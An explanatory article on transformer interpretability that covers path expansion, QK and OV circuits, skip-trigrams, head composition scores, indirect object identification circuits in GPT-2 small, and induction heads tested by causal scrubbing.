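# Path expansion, head composition and virtual attention heads in transformers

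## Writing a transformer as a sum of paths

Path expansion is a way to work out how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, arrives at its predictions. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and path expansion multiplies these out into a sum with one term for each path from input to output. Some paths go through a single attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, and others go through several heads in turn. When one head's output feeds a later head, this is called head composition. In one form of composition, a pair of heads acts like an extra head, called a "virtual attention head".

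Most of this vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to reverse-engineer language models, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program, and they began with the smallest models that still did something interesting. These had zero, one or two layers and contained only attention, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function at each position separately. The team left out MLP layers, which they had made little progress in understanding, and omitted layer normalisation, a rescaling step, from their equations.

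### The parts of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, here of about 50,000. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, which has 768 entries in a model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that each layer reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the resulting vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token before they become probabilities.

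The logits of a model with no layers are W_U W_E applied to the current token. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so at best it can learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Attention heads bring in information from earlier words. At each position, a head uses the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to compute three short vectors from the residual stream: the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is an attention score. The softmax function exponentiates each query's scores and divides them by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. These weights form the attention pattern A, whose entry A_ij is the share of attention that position i (the destination) gives to position j (the source). Positions after i get zero weight.

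What the head then adds to the residual stream takes three steps to compute. Write x_j for the vector at position j.

1. The value at each source position is v_j = W_V x_j.
2. The destination takes a weighted average of the values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. An output matrix carries that average back to the full width of the residual stream, giving W_O r_i.

Every step is a matrix multiplication, so they collapse into one. The output at position i is Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j, or for all positions at once:

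h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The tensor product ⊗ here means that A mixes vectors across positions, while W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position in the same way. The value and output matrices appear only as a product, so they can be combined into one matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. Likewise, the query and key matrices appear in the attention pattern, A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x), only as the product W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. A head therefore separates into a QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it writes when it attends there. The merged matrices are easier to reason about but inefficient to run, because each is 768 by 768 with rank at most 64.

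### Multiplying out one layer

Textbook descriptions of attention stack the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head shows that this amounts to running each head separately and adding up the outputs. A one-layer model is then a product of three factors, the unembedding, the attention layer and the embedding:

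T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

The first Id in the middle factor is the residual stream passing the layer by unchanged. Tensor products multiply side by side, (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD, so the brackets open up easily:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E

With 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms. The direct path, W_U W_E, is the same as the zero-layer model and can only contribute statistics about adjacent tokens. Each of the other 12 terms is a path from a token's embedding through one head to the logits at a later position.

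These matrices are useful because they relate tokens to tokens, without reference to the residual stream's 768 coordinates, which have no meaning individually. W_U W_OV^h W_E has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another token. In the first layer, the attention scores come from W_E^T W_QK^h W_E, which has an entry for every pair of destination and source tokens. Position also affects the scores, and a few heads in these models attend mainly by relative position, such as to the token just before.

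All the nonlinearity is in the attention patterns A^h. If we run the model on a text, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Each token contributes separately to the logits at each later position, and these contributions add up. Elhage and colleagues call this freezing the attention patterns. The frozen model is exact for the original text, but if one word changes, the real model computes new patterns. Freezing therefore explains what the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did.

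Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* claims little novelty for this algebra. It credits Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, with the same path structure. That paper proves that the output of an attention-only network of any depth is a sum over paths, each with a product of attention matrices on one side of the input and a product of weight matrices on the other. Only the attention product changes with the input. A path may skip layers, so a network with L layers of H heads has (L choose l) · H^l paths that pass through exactly l heads. Dong and colleagues used the result to show that attention without skip connections or MLP layers rapidly makes the vectors at all positions alike as depth grows. The Anthropic paper's contribution was to apply the decomposition to reverse-engineering particular trained models.

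### Heads as tables of skip-trigrams

For a source token A, a later destination token B and a candidate next token C, the QK table contains a score for B attending to A, and the OV table contains the effect of A on the logit of C. Together the two entries raise or lower the probability of C in the sequence "A … B C", which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. They searched the tables of their one-layer models for large entries and found many skip-trigrams that made sense, such as "Israel … K" followed by "nes", where "K" and "nes" form the beginning of "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

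Most of the observed behavior was copying. A typical head attends to an earlier word that could plausibly come next and raises the logit of that same word. Some heads do a slightly more complex kind of copying that handles differences in tokenization. A name like "Ralph" is often a single token when a space precedes it, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", when there is no space. These heads attend from "R" back to the earlier whole name and raise the logit of "alph".

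The split between the tables also produces mistakes. A head represents a function of three tokens as a product of two functions of two tokens, f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b) · f_2(a,c), and many three-way relationships don't factor this way. The paper's example is a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose "in" and "at" each give 0.5 of their attention to an earlier "keep", and the OV circuit adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" under full attention. After "keep … in", the head correctly adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to "mind", but it also adds 2 to "bay". After "keep … at", it adds the same 2 to both. Raising the attention from "at" to 0.75 would only raise both increments to 3, because the destination token affects how much the head writes, not what it writes. The direct path can reduce the error by lowering "mind" after every "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier.

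Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, give this restriction a general form. They prove that one layer of attention without the softmax, given a wide enough embedding, can represent any function of the form Σ_j f(i,j) w_j. Here f(i,j), the strength of the effect, depends on both tokens, while w_j, its content, depends only on the source token. For three-way relationships they propose a separate mechanism, HyperAttention. The problem also appeared in toy models that Anthropic's interpretability team trained for *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. The training text had more clashing skip-trigrams than the models had heads, and the models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads, so looking at one head alone would be misleading.

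Searching for large entries gives only anecdotal evidence of copying, so Elhage and colleagues also measured it using the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix M = W_U W_OV^h W_E. If Mv = λv with λ positive, then v is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, such as a group of plural words that make one another more likely. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were substantially copying, which agreed with what they found by inspecting the tables by hand.

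The test has a hole, and the authors point it out. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some token less likely to recur. A case with a vocabulary of two is enough to show it:

M = [ −1 −2 ; 3 4 ]

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but, as the first column shows, attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The eigenvalues always sum to the diagonal (here −1 + 4 = 3), so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying on average over the vocabulary, but not for every token. A surplus of positive eigenvalues is still fairly strong evidence that a trained head copies, because it is unlikely to arise by chance.

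With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Twelve heads, each with an expanded OV matrix and an expanded QK matrix, have about 60 billion. The entries are also hard to interpret individually. A head may have a zero entry because another head already does the job. Adding a constant to all the scores of one destination token changes nothing after the softmax, so scores for different destination tokens are not comparable. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares this understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, or a large database one knows how to query. According to the paper, no "algorithmic mystery" remains, but there is far too much content for anyone to hold in mind.

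### The dispute over skip-trigrams

The paper's summary states that one-layer attention-only transformers "are an ensemble of bigram and 'skip-trigram'" models, and that the tables for these models can be read directly from the weights. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first read this as a mathematical claim and showed that it is false in that sense. He argued that the softmax makes attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. The effect of a source token therefore depends on which other tokens are present.

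His example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. The first letter alone leaves T and F equally likely, and so does the second. If a model adds up skip-trigrams, its preference for T over F after Q is s(first) + s(second) + k, where s is a fixed contribution from each letter and k is a constant. Predicting T correctly requires s(A) + s(C) + k and s(B) + s(D) + k to be positive. Predicting F correctly requires s(A) + s(D) + k and s(B) + s(C) + k to be negative. But the first two expressions have the same total as the last two, and that total cannot be both positive and negative, so no set of skip-trigrams solves the task.

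One attention layer with two heads is enough for an example. The table gives each head's attention scores from Q and what the head writes when it attends to each letter.

| Source letter | Head 1: score | Head 1: writes | Head 2: score | Head 2: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
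| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On "ACQ", head 1 attends to C rather than A and writes T, while head 2 puts all its attention on A and writes nothing. On "BCQ", head 1 puts all its attention on B and writes nothing, while head 2 attends to C rather than B and writes F. A and B therefore determine which head is active, even though attending to them writes nothing. Reading the tables as skip-trigrams hides this, because "C … Q T" in head 1 and "C … Q F" in head 2 appear to cancel, and A and B appear to have no effect.

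Shlegeris thought something similar could easily happen in real models. A head that suggests related nouns in news articles might turn off in computer code by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing. Explaining the purpose of any single attention score would then require knowing which tokens tend to occur together.

Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, replied that he already thought of skip-trigrams as competing for attention, though he had not realised that competition could produce this behaviour. He compared the QK table to a table of binding affinities between proteins. One protein can block another by binding more strongly, and the affinities still describe both correctly. He said the paper used "independent" to describe separate heads, not skip-trigrams within a head. The paper mentions in a footnote that the softmax involves every source token.

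Olah's version accurately describes the mechanism, because the two tables, together with the positional terms and the softmax, determine everything the attention layer does. The stronger reading, in which each skip-trigram makes its own fixed contribution, is false only because of the softmax. In the layer without softmax that Ustaomeroglu and Qu analyse, the contributions of the source tokens add, so such a layer would be a set of skip-trigrams.

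How far an ordinary head departs from additivity depends on its attention scores. A head might attend to a start-of-text token, where it writes nothing, unless some relevant word appears. If the start token scores 5 and the word scores 0, one copy of the word gets a weight of 0.0067 and two copies get 0.0133 between them, which is almost perfectly additive. If the start token scores 0 and the word scores 10, one copy gets a weight of more than 0.9999, so a second copy adds almost nothing. Participants in a Redwood research programme tried to measure the fit in trained language models, and Shlegeris could say only that the models were somewhat but not excellently described by bigrams and skip-trigrams.

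Trained toy models do exploit the competition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reports that two heads can fit a large number of clashing skip-trigrams, such as "0 … 1" followed by 4 and "0 … 2" followed by 5, with zero loss. In the simplest form, one head always attends to the current token and adds to the score of the answer that would be correct if 0 had appeared earlier. The other head attends to 0 if it is there and writes nothing. If 0 is absent, this second head attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added. A second head can therefore repair the "keep … in bay" error, which is a limit of one head, but the token 0 then seems to do nothing in the skip-trigram tables. The trained heads divided the skip-trigrams between them, and their roles were less tidy than in this simplest form. A one-layer model with two heads can even learn indirect object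 identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names, which is also beyond any set of skip-trigrams.

One can compute the tables directly from the weights, but recent evidence suggests that the large entries may not be the important ones. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer model with an MLP layer from 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions, internal features and logits. On the direct path, the strongest connection from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This is probably because 4,096 tokens share a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so the model cannot set each connection separately.

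A connection's size was sometimes a good guide to its importance, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest connections led to plausible continuations. In general, though, Turner and colleagues had to run the model over hundreds of millions of tokens to find which connections affected its output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of prediction error). Choosing which connections to remove by their size did far worse. Shlegeris seems to have been right on this point. The weights are enough to write down the tables, but finding the entries that matter also requires data.

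## Three ways one attention head feeds another

If the heads of a two-layer attention-only model did not interact, the model would amount to a one-layer model with twice as many heads. The second layer adds something new only when its heads use what first-layer heads have written to the residual stream. A head reads the stream through three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, so Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition between an earlier head h1 and a later head h2:

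- Q-composition: h1 writes at the destination position, and its output becomes part of h2's query.
- K-composition: h1 writes at a source position, and its output becomes part of h2's key for that position.
- V-composition: h1 writes at a source position, and its output becomes part of the value that h2 moves from there.

Q- and K-composition change where h2 attends. V-composition changes what h2 moves without changing its attention pattern. In V-composition, the two heads together act like an extra head, because moving information twice in a row amounts to one longer move. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head this way, because h1's output affects h2's attention scores, which then pass through the softmax.

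GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, contains all three kinds of composition. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability, called indirect object identification, to a circuit of 26 heads. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied one connection of each kind among such heads. At the second "John", a duplicate-token head writes a signal that the name is a repeat. An inhibition head attends from the end of the sentence to that position and moves the signal to the end (V-composition). Its output then changes the query of a name mover head, which attends less to "John" and copies "Mary" (Q-composition). In their K-composition example, a previous-token head feeds the keys of an induction head.

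### Expanding an attention score

The path expansion of the logits leaves out Q- and K-composition, because it treats attention patterns as given. To see them, we have to expand the attention scores of the second layer. Write e_i for the embedding of the token at position i. After a first layer with 12 heads, the residual stream at that position is

x_i = e_i + Σ_h Σ_m A^h_im W_OV^h e_m

The input to h2 at each position is a sum of 13 parts, the embedding and one output from each of the 12 earlier heads. The score that h2 gives to source j from destination i is x_i^T W_QK^h2 x_j. Both x_i on the query side and x_j on the key side have 13 parts, so multiplying out gives 169 terms.

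| Composition | Number of terms | Form of each term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | e_i^T W_QK^h2 e_j |
| Q only | 12 | Σ_m A^h_im e_m^T (W_OV^h)^T W_QK^h2 e_j |
| K only | 12 | Σ_n A^h_jn e_i^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h e_n |
| Q and K | 144 | Σ_m Σ_n A^h_im A^g_jn e_m^T (W_OV^h)^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^g e_n |

In the last row, h and g can be any two first-layer heads, including the same head twice. V-composition is absent because attention scores do not depend on values.

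Every term compares two tokens, but with composition these need not be the tokens at positions i and j. If h attends to the previous token, its K-only term compares the current token with the token before the source, which is how induction heads find their target. A one-layer model can't make this comparison, because its scores depend only on the tokens at i and j and their positions.

Adding a constant to all of a destination's scores doesn't change the softmax output, so a term can be large and still have no effect on the attention pattern. Its effect depends on how much it varies from one source to another.

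The number of terms also grows quickly with depth. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads the sum of an embedding, 132 heads and 11 MLP layers. Counting each of these as one part gives 144² = 20,736 terms for every attention score. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the scores on a given prompt into contributions from pairs of weight subcomponents, which are smaller than whole heads.

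### The composition score

To find out which heads compose without going through all the terms, Elhage and colleagues compute a score from the weights. For K-composition it is

||W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1||_F / (||W_QK^h2||_F ||W_OV^h1||_F)

The Frobenius norm, ||·||_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Q-composition score replaces W_QK^h2 with its transpose, and the V-composition score replaces it with W_OV^h2. The score lies between 0 and 1 because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.

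Suppose that the residual stream has two dimensions and that h1 writes only along the first:

W_OV^h1 = [ 1 0 ; 0 0 ]

If h2's keys read the first dimension, as with W_QK^h2 = [ 1 0 ; 0 0 ], the product is the same matrix, all three norms are 1, and the score is 1. If they read the second dimension instead, as with W_QK^h2 = [ 0 1 ; 0 0 ], the product is the zero matrix and the score is 0.

Heads in trained models fall between these extremes. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into components, each of which reads one direction and writes another with a strength given by its singular value. *formalizing composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the SVD to show that the score compares each direction h1 writes with each direction h2 reads, and gives a match more weight if both singular values are large. A high score therefore means that the strongest directions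 line up.

The raw scores are hard to interpret. If two heads have rank 64 and equal singular values, and h2 reads exactly the directions that h1 writes, the match is perfect but the score is only 8 / (8 × 8) = 0.125. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a smaller denominator, which pairs the singular values of the two matrices in order of size and would raise this score to 1. Two unrelated heads in a 768-dimensional stream have a raw score of about 1/√768, or 0.036, rather than 0, because random directions are rarely exactly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

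### The correction to the first figure

When Elhage and colleagues plotted these scores for a two-layer model, they saw only K-composition, and it involved only one first-layer head. That head attends mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads that read from it are induction heads. They concluded that most heads did not compose and were roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

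They later found a bug in their code. The product W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 is a 768 by 768 matrix made of four thinner factors, W_Q^T W_K from h2 and W_O W_V from h1. Moving W_Q^T from the front to the back gives a 64 by 64 matrix, which is much faster to work with. This is a valid shortcut for the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for AB and BA, but the Frobenius norm can change. For example:

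A = [ 0 1 ; 0 0 ], B = [ 1 0 ; 0 0 ]

Here AB is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while BA equals A, with norm 1. Both products have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues.

The reordered product places h1's value matrix next to h2's query matrix. It is large only if h2's keys read what h1 writes and h2's queries read the same directions as h1's values. Induction heads meet both conditions because they compare the current token with a token that the earlier head has moved. The bug therefore highlighted induction heads and hid other composition, which is probably why the figure looked so clean.

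The corrected figure shows that K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. It also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly because two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected no other figure. The account of induction heads still holds, except for the claim that only one first-layer head takes part.

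### Testing the score in GPT-2 small

The composition score measures whether h2 could read what h1 writes. It doesn't measure whether h1 writes anything relevant on real text, or whether what it writes changes h2's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found their circuit by intervening on the model while it ran, so their circuit offers an independent check on the score.

Merullo and colleagues found that heads known to interact did not reliably have higher plain composition scores than random heads. Splitting each head into its 64 SVD components helped a lot. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) scored 5 standard deviations above that head's average component when paired with name mover head 9.9. Deleting the best-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally weakened the name mover's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. The method also detected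 the V-composition between duplicate-token and inhibition heads, but no component stood out in the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few strong directions. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength. It adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the 64-dimensional space that h1 can write to and the 64-dimensional space that h2's queries, keys or values can read from. The result ranges from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 64 for identical ones. In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was large for just two pairs of heads, which joined the two main previous-token heads to the main induction head. The composition score was large for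 only one of these pairs and fairly high for many others.

In GPT-2 small, the composition score and the projection kernel mostly agree. Over all pairs of heads, their rank correlations are 0.885 for Q-composition, 0.844 for K-composition and 0.866 for V-composition. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. Part of this fall is an artefact, because selecting pairs that score high on at least one measure lowers the correlation. But the two measures do favour different top pairs, which are the ones a researcher would look at. The composition score's top 20 connections of each kind involve 46 heads, of which only 16 belong to classes with a known role, mostly in indirect object identification. The projection kernel's top connections are more concentrated on heads with known roles. This is an imperfect test, because a head without a known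 role may have one that nobody has studied.

The projection kernel recovered known Q-composition from an inhibition head to a name mover head, and K-composition from previous-token heads to induction heads. Its top 20 connections for V-composition did not include the one from duplicate-token to inhibition heads, and only one of the 20 joined two heads with known roles. The SVD method missed K-composition instead, so a researcher who had only the weights would not know which method to trust for a new pair of heads.

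### Adding data from a forward pass

Running the model even once gives much better results. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) record one run, fix the attention weights and MLP activations at their recorded values, and trace credit for the prediction backwards. At each head, they split the credit equally among the query, key and value branches, then divide each branch's share among earlier components according to how much they contributed. They applied this to 100 indirect object identification prompts in GPT-2 small, starting from the later head in each connection that Wang and colleagues had found. The table shows how high the expected earlier heads ranked.

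| Connection | Kind | Median rank without layer-0 heads | How often found | Median rank with layer-0 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition to name mover | Q | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Duplicate-token to inhibition | V | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction to inhibition | V | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token to induction | K | 3 | 98% | 7 |

The method also distinguishes between kinds of composition. On the key side of the same name mover heads, inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10 and appeared 48% of the time. But because each branch gets a fixed third of the credit, the ranks only compare earlier heads within one kind of composition, and can't show whether a head depends more on Q-composition than on K- or V-composition.

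The last column shows a more serious problem. Heads in layer 0 rank high on almost any prompt, whether or not it involves the task. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on matched prompts in which no name repeats. Duplicate-token head 3.0's share of the credit entering the inhibition heads fell from 4.39% to 0.21%, while the layer-0 heads still appeared nearly every time. They compare the layer-0 heads to a bias term, a constant the model adds regardless of its input. A large contribution on the task's prompts therefore doesn't prove that the task depends on that component.

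A component's contribution to later heads' attention scores generally tracks its causal effect fairly well. In five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues measured how much each component shifted these scores through the later heads' keys. They then removed the component's output from the input to later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.86.

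*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) combines weights and data more closely in a method called ACC++. The method starts with a head that attends from one token to another. ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output along the SVD directions of the head's W_QK. Each combination of component and direction is a candidate signal. The method estimates how much each signal raises the attention weight and removes the strongest ones in turn until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become the connections in a circuit, on the query side or the key side. The method then repeats the process for the earlier heads.

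For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the average ACC++ circuit had 85 nodes and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for its predecessor, ACC. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, it had 215 connections instead of 7,086. A smaller circuit isn't necessarily more accurate, and the threshold is a rule of thumb. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. But both methods test whether removing signals stops the head from attending, and ACC++ passes this test with far fewer signals.

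Name mover head 9.9 uses different signals depending on whether the correct name comes first or second. When it comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labelling system labels "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the head relies on more general signals about sentence structure. The combined query-side signals in the two cases have negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. A composition score can't reflect this difference because it is one fixed number per pair of heads. Franco and colleagues note that their labels are only suggestive, because a language model wrote and judged them.

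### Composition in a model trained for one task

In GPT-2 small, indirect object identification involves all three kinds of composition, but the task can be done without any of them. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny attention-only models on a symbolic version of the task. Each input has a start token, two names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, after which the model must give the name that was not repeated. Six names allow only 60 possible sequences, and the models trained on all of them, so their accuracy doesn't measure how well they handle new inputs.

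A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, while a one-layer model with two heads reached 100% accuracy. One of the two heads writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the other writes roughly the correct name's direction minus the incorrect name's. Adding the outputs gives (correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct, so the incorrect name cancels out.

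Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which could have used the same solution without composition. He tested whether it did by subtracting the first head's output from what the second head read through W_Q, W_K or W_V, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% without Q-composition, 93.33% without V-composition and 26.67% without K-composition. The model therefore depended mostly on Q- and V-composition, although Adhikari's abstract attributes its behaviour mainly to "query-key interactions". By contrast, K-composition was the most prominent type in the two-layer language model that Elhage and colleagues studied.

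A model that had only lost track of which name repeated could still guess between the two and be right half the time. Accuracy near zero means that the ablated model chose wrong answers systematically, so the subtraction did more than remove information. The drops in accuracy are good evidence that the second head uses the first head's output, but weaker evidence about how much each kind of composition contributes. Adhikari suggests that training finds a solution with composition more easily than one that keeps two heads separate. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single small architecture.

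## Induction heads as a test of the theory

An induction head continues an earlier pattern in the text by finding a previous occurrence of the current token and raising the logit of the token that followed it. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models are a good test of path expansion, because the algebra specifies which term of the attention score should find the match and what the matrix in that term should look like.

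### How the circuit works

The name "Dursley", from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose a model has read "D urs ley … D urs" and has to predict the next token.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "ley" attends to "urs" and writes a transformed copy of it into the residual stream at "ley".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" computes its query from "urs". The key at "ley" contains the copy of "urs" from step 1, so the two match and the head attends to "ley".
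3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the start-of-text token and does nothing.

Step 2 is one of the K-only terms in the expanded attention score. As a tensor product, it is

Id ⊗ A^h1 ⊗ (W_E^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E)

Id means the query uses the destination's own token, and A^h1 means the key uses a token that h1 has moved. If h1 attends only to the previous token, this term adds one entry of the bracketed matrix, M, to the score. The entry is in the row of the destination token and the column of the token before the source. For an induction head, this entry must be large when the two tokens are equal, so M should have large positive numbers on its diagonal.

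For example, suppose a context has 100 tokens with one match, and M has 8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If no other term contributes to the attention scores, the matching position gets e^8 / (e^8 + 99), or 97% of the attention. With 4 on the diagonal, it would get only 36%.

Unlike the copying heads in one-layer models, an induction head relies only on repetition in the context, so it works even for tokens that never appeared together in training. Induction heads can also be built with Q-composition instead of K-composition. If the residual stream contains position embeddings, an earlier head at the second "urs" can fetch the position of the first "urs", and a later head can attend to the token after it.

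### The same circuit in terms of features

In 2021 the team had no method for finding features, the directions in a model's internal vectors that stand for interpretable properties. Chris Olah returned to the circuit once they had one, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes. For a feature X, he writes prev(X) for the feature that X was present at the previous token, and say(X) for the feature that makes the model output something with X. The circuit then consists of three relations:

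- The previous-token head turns X into prev(X).
- The induction head's QK circuit matches a query containing X with a key containing prev(X).
- The induction head's OV circuit turns X into say(X).

Olah adds that the QK circuit can also match a query containing prev(Y) with a key containing prev(prev(Y)). In the example, this would let the head check that "D" came before both occurrences of "urs".

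This version explains why it was reasonable to measure eigenvalues. In a small model, the token embeddings serve roughly as a list of the simplest features X, and the unembeddings as a list of the corresponding say(X). A copying circuit connects each X mainly to its own say(X), so its matrix is roughly diagonal with positive entries and has positive eigenvalues. The same reasoning applies to M. The feature version also covers more than repeated tokens, since X could be a meaning or a sound.

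### The evidence from 2021

Elhage and colleagues first tested the heads on random tokens. They drew a sequence uniformly from the vocabulary and repeated it three times, so the heads couldn't rely on the usual statistics of language. The induction heads still attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. This is strong evidence about what the heads do, but it doesn't show how they do it, because the position-based algorithm would produce the same attention pattern.

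The second test used the weights. M should match equal tokens and W_U W_OV^h2 W_E should copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. In a plot of every head by how positive the eigenvalues of each matrix were, all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both sets were positive.

The team chose these heads for their high K-composition and then tested the K-composition term. They argue that this isn't circular because high K-composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in M, let alone in the OV circuit. The algebra supports this, since negating W_QK^h2 leaves the composition score unchanged but flips the sign of every eigenvalue of M, which would turn a head that attends to matches into one that attends away from them. The bug in their original score did favour heads that resemble induction heads, but the faulty score was also a norm, so it couldn't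 select for sign either.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* provides a way to measure how much of the heads' effect on predictions comes from this simple circuit, which neither test does. The method treats an explanation as a claim about which internal activations don't matter. Researchers replace those activations with ones from a different text and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

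Redwood Research applied this to another two-layer attention-only model, which had 8 heads per layer, two of them induction heads. The test passages came from web text and ended in tokens after which induction is generally useful. The model's loss on these passages was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text and the rest of the model received the correct passage. The researchers scored each explanation by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

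In the textbook account, the induction heads' queries and values come only from token embeddings, and their keys come only from what the previous-token head writes about the previous token. The first row of the table shows the result when everything else came from the other text.

| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
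| All first-layer heads, nearest tokens only | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified, the fourth scrubbed again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the figure for all three inputs together is close to the product of their separate figures (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36). Errors in the queries, keys and values therefore seem to compound, so an account that looks tolerable for each input alone can fail badly for all three together.

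The second row adds the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads' weights are probably adapted to this change. The attention weights still come from the other text, so this row leaves out any effect of context on first-layer attention. The third row lets queries and keys use the last three tokens, so the heads can match longer patterns such as "D urs".

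The fourth row has the highest recovery but offers the least explanation, because it runs the previous-token head and three others unchanged. Those three heads attend mainly to copies of the current token, wherever they occur. In the first layer, a copy of a token yields the same output as the token itself, so the researchers could treat these heads as always attending to the current position. This more specific account recovered 86%. The last row also accounts for cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or "an". Redwood Research's headline figure of 89% comes from this last version, which is in an appendix, while the main text ends at 86%.

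Some people cited these results as evidence against the 2021 paper. One of its authors replied that the paper had called K-composition with a previous-token head the "minimal" way to make an induction head, and had shown a head in a larger model that matched several tokens. On this view, Redwood Research refined the description of one behaviour rather than finding that the heads do several unrelated things. That seems right, since most of the additions still match the current context with an earlier one. But 35% is a low score for the minimal circuit in a model this small, so positive eigenvalues are poor evidence that a description is complete.

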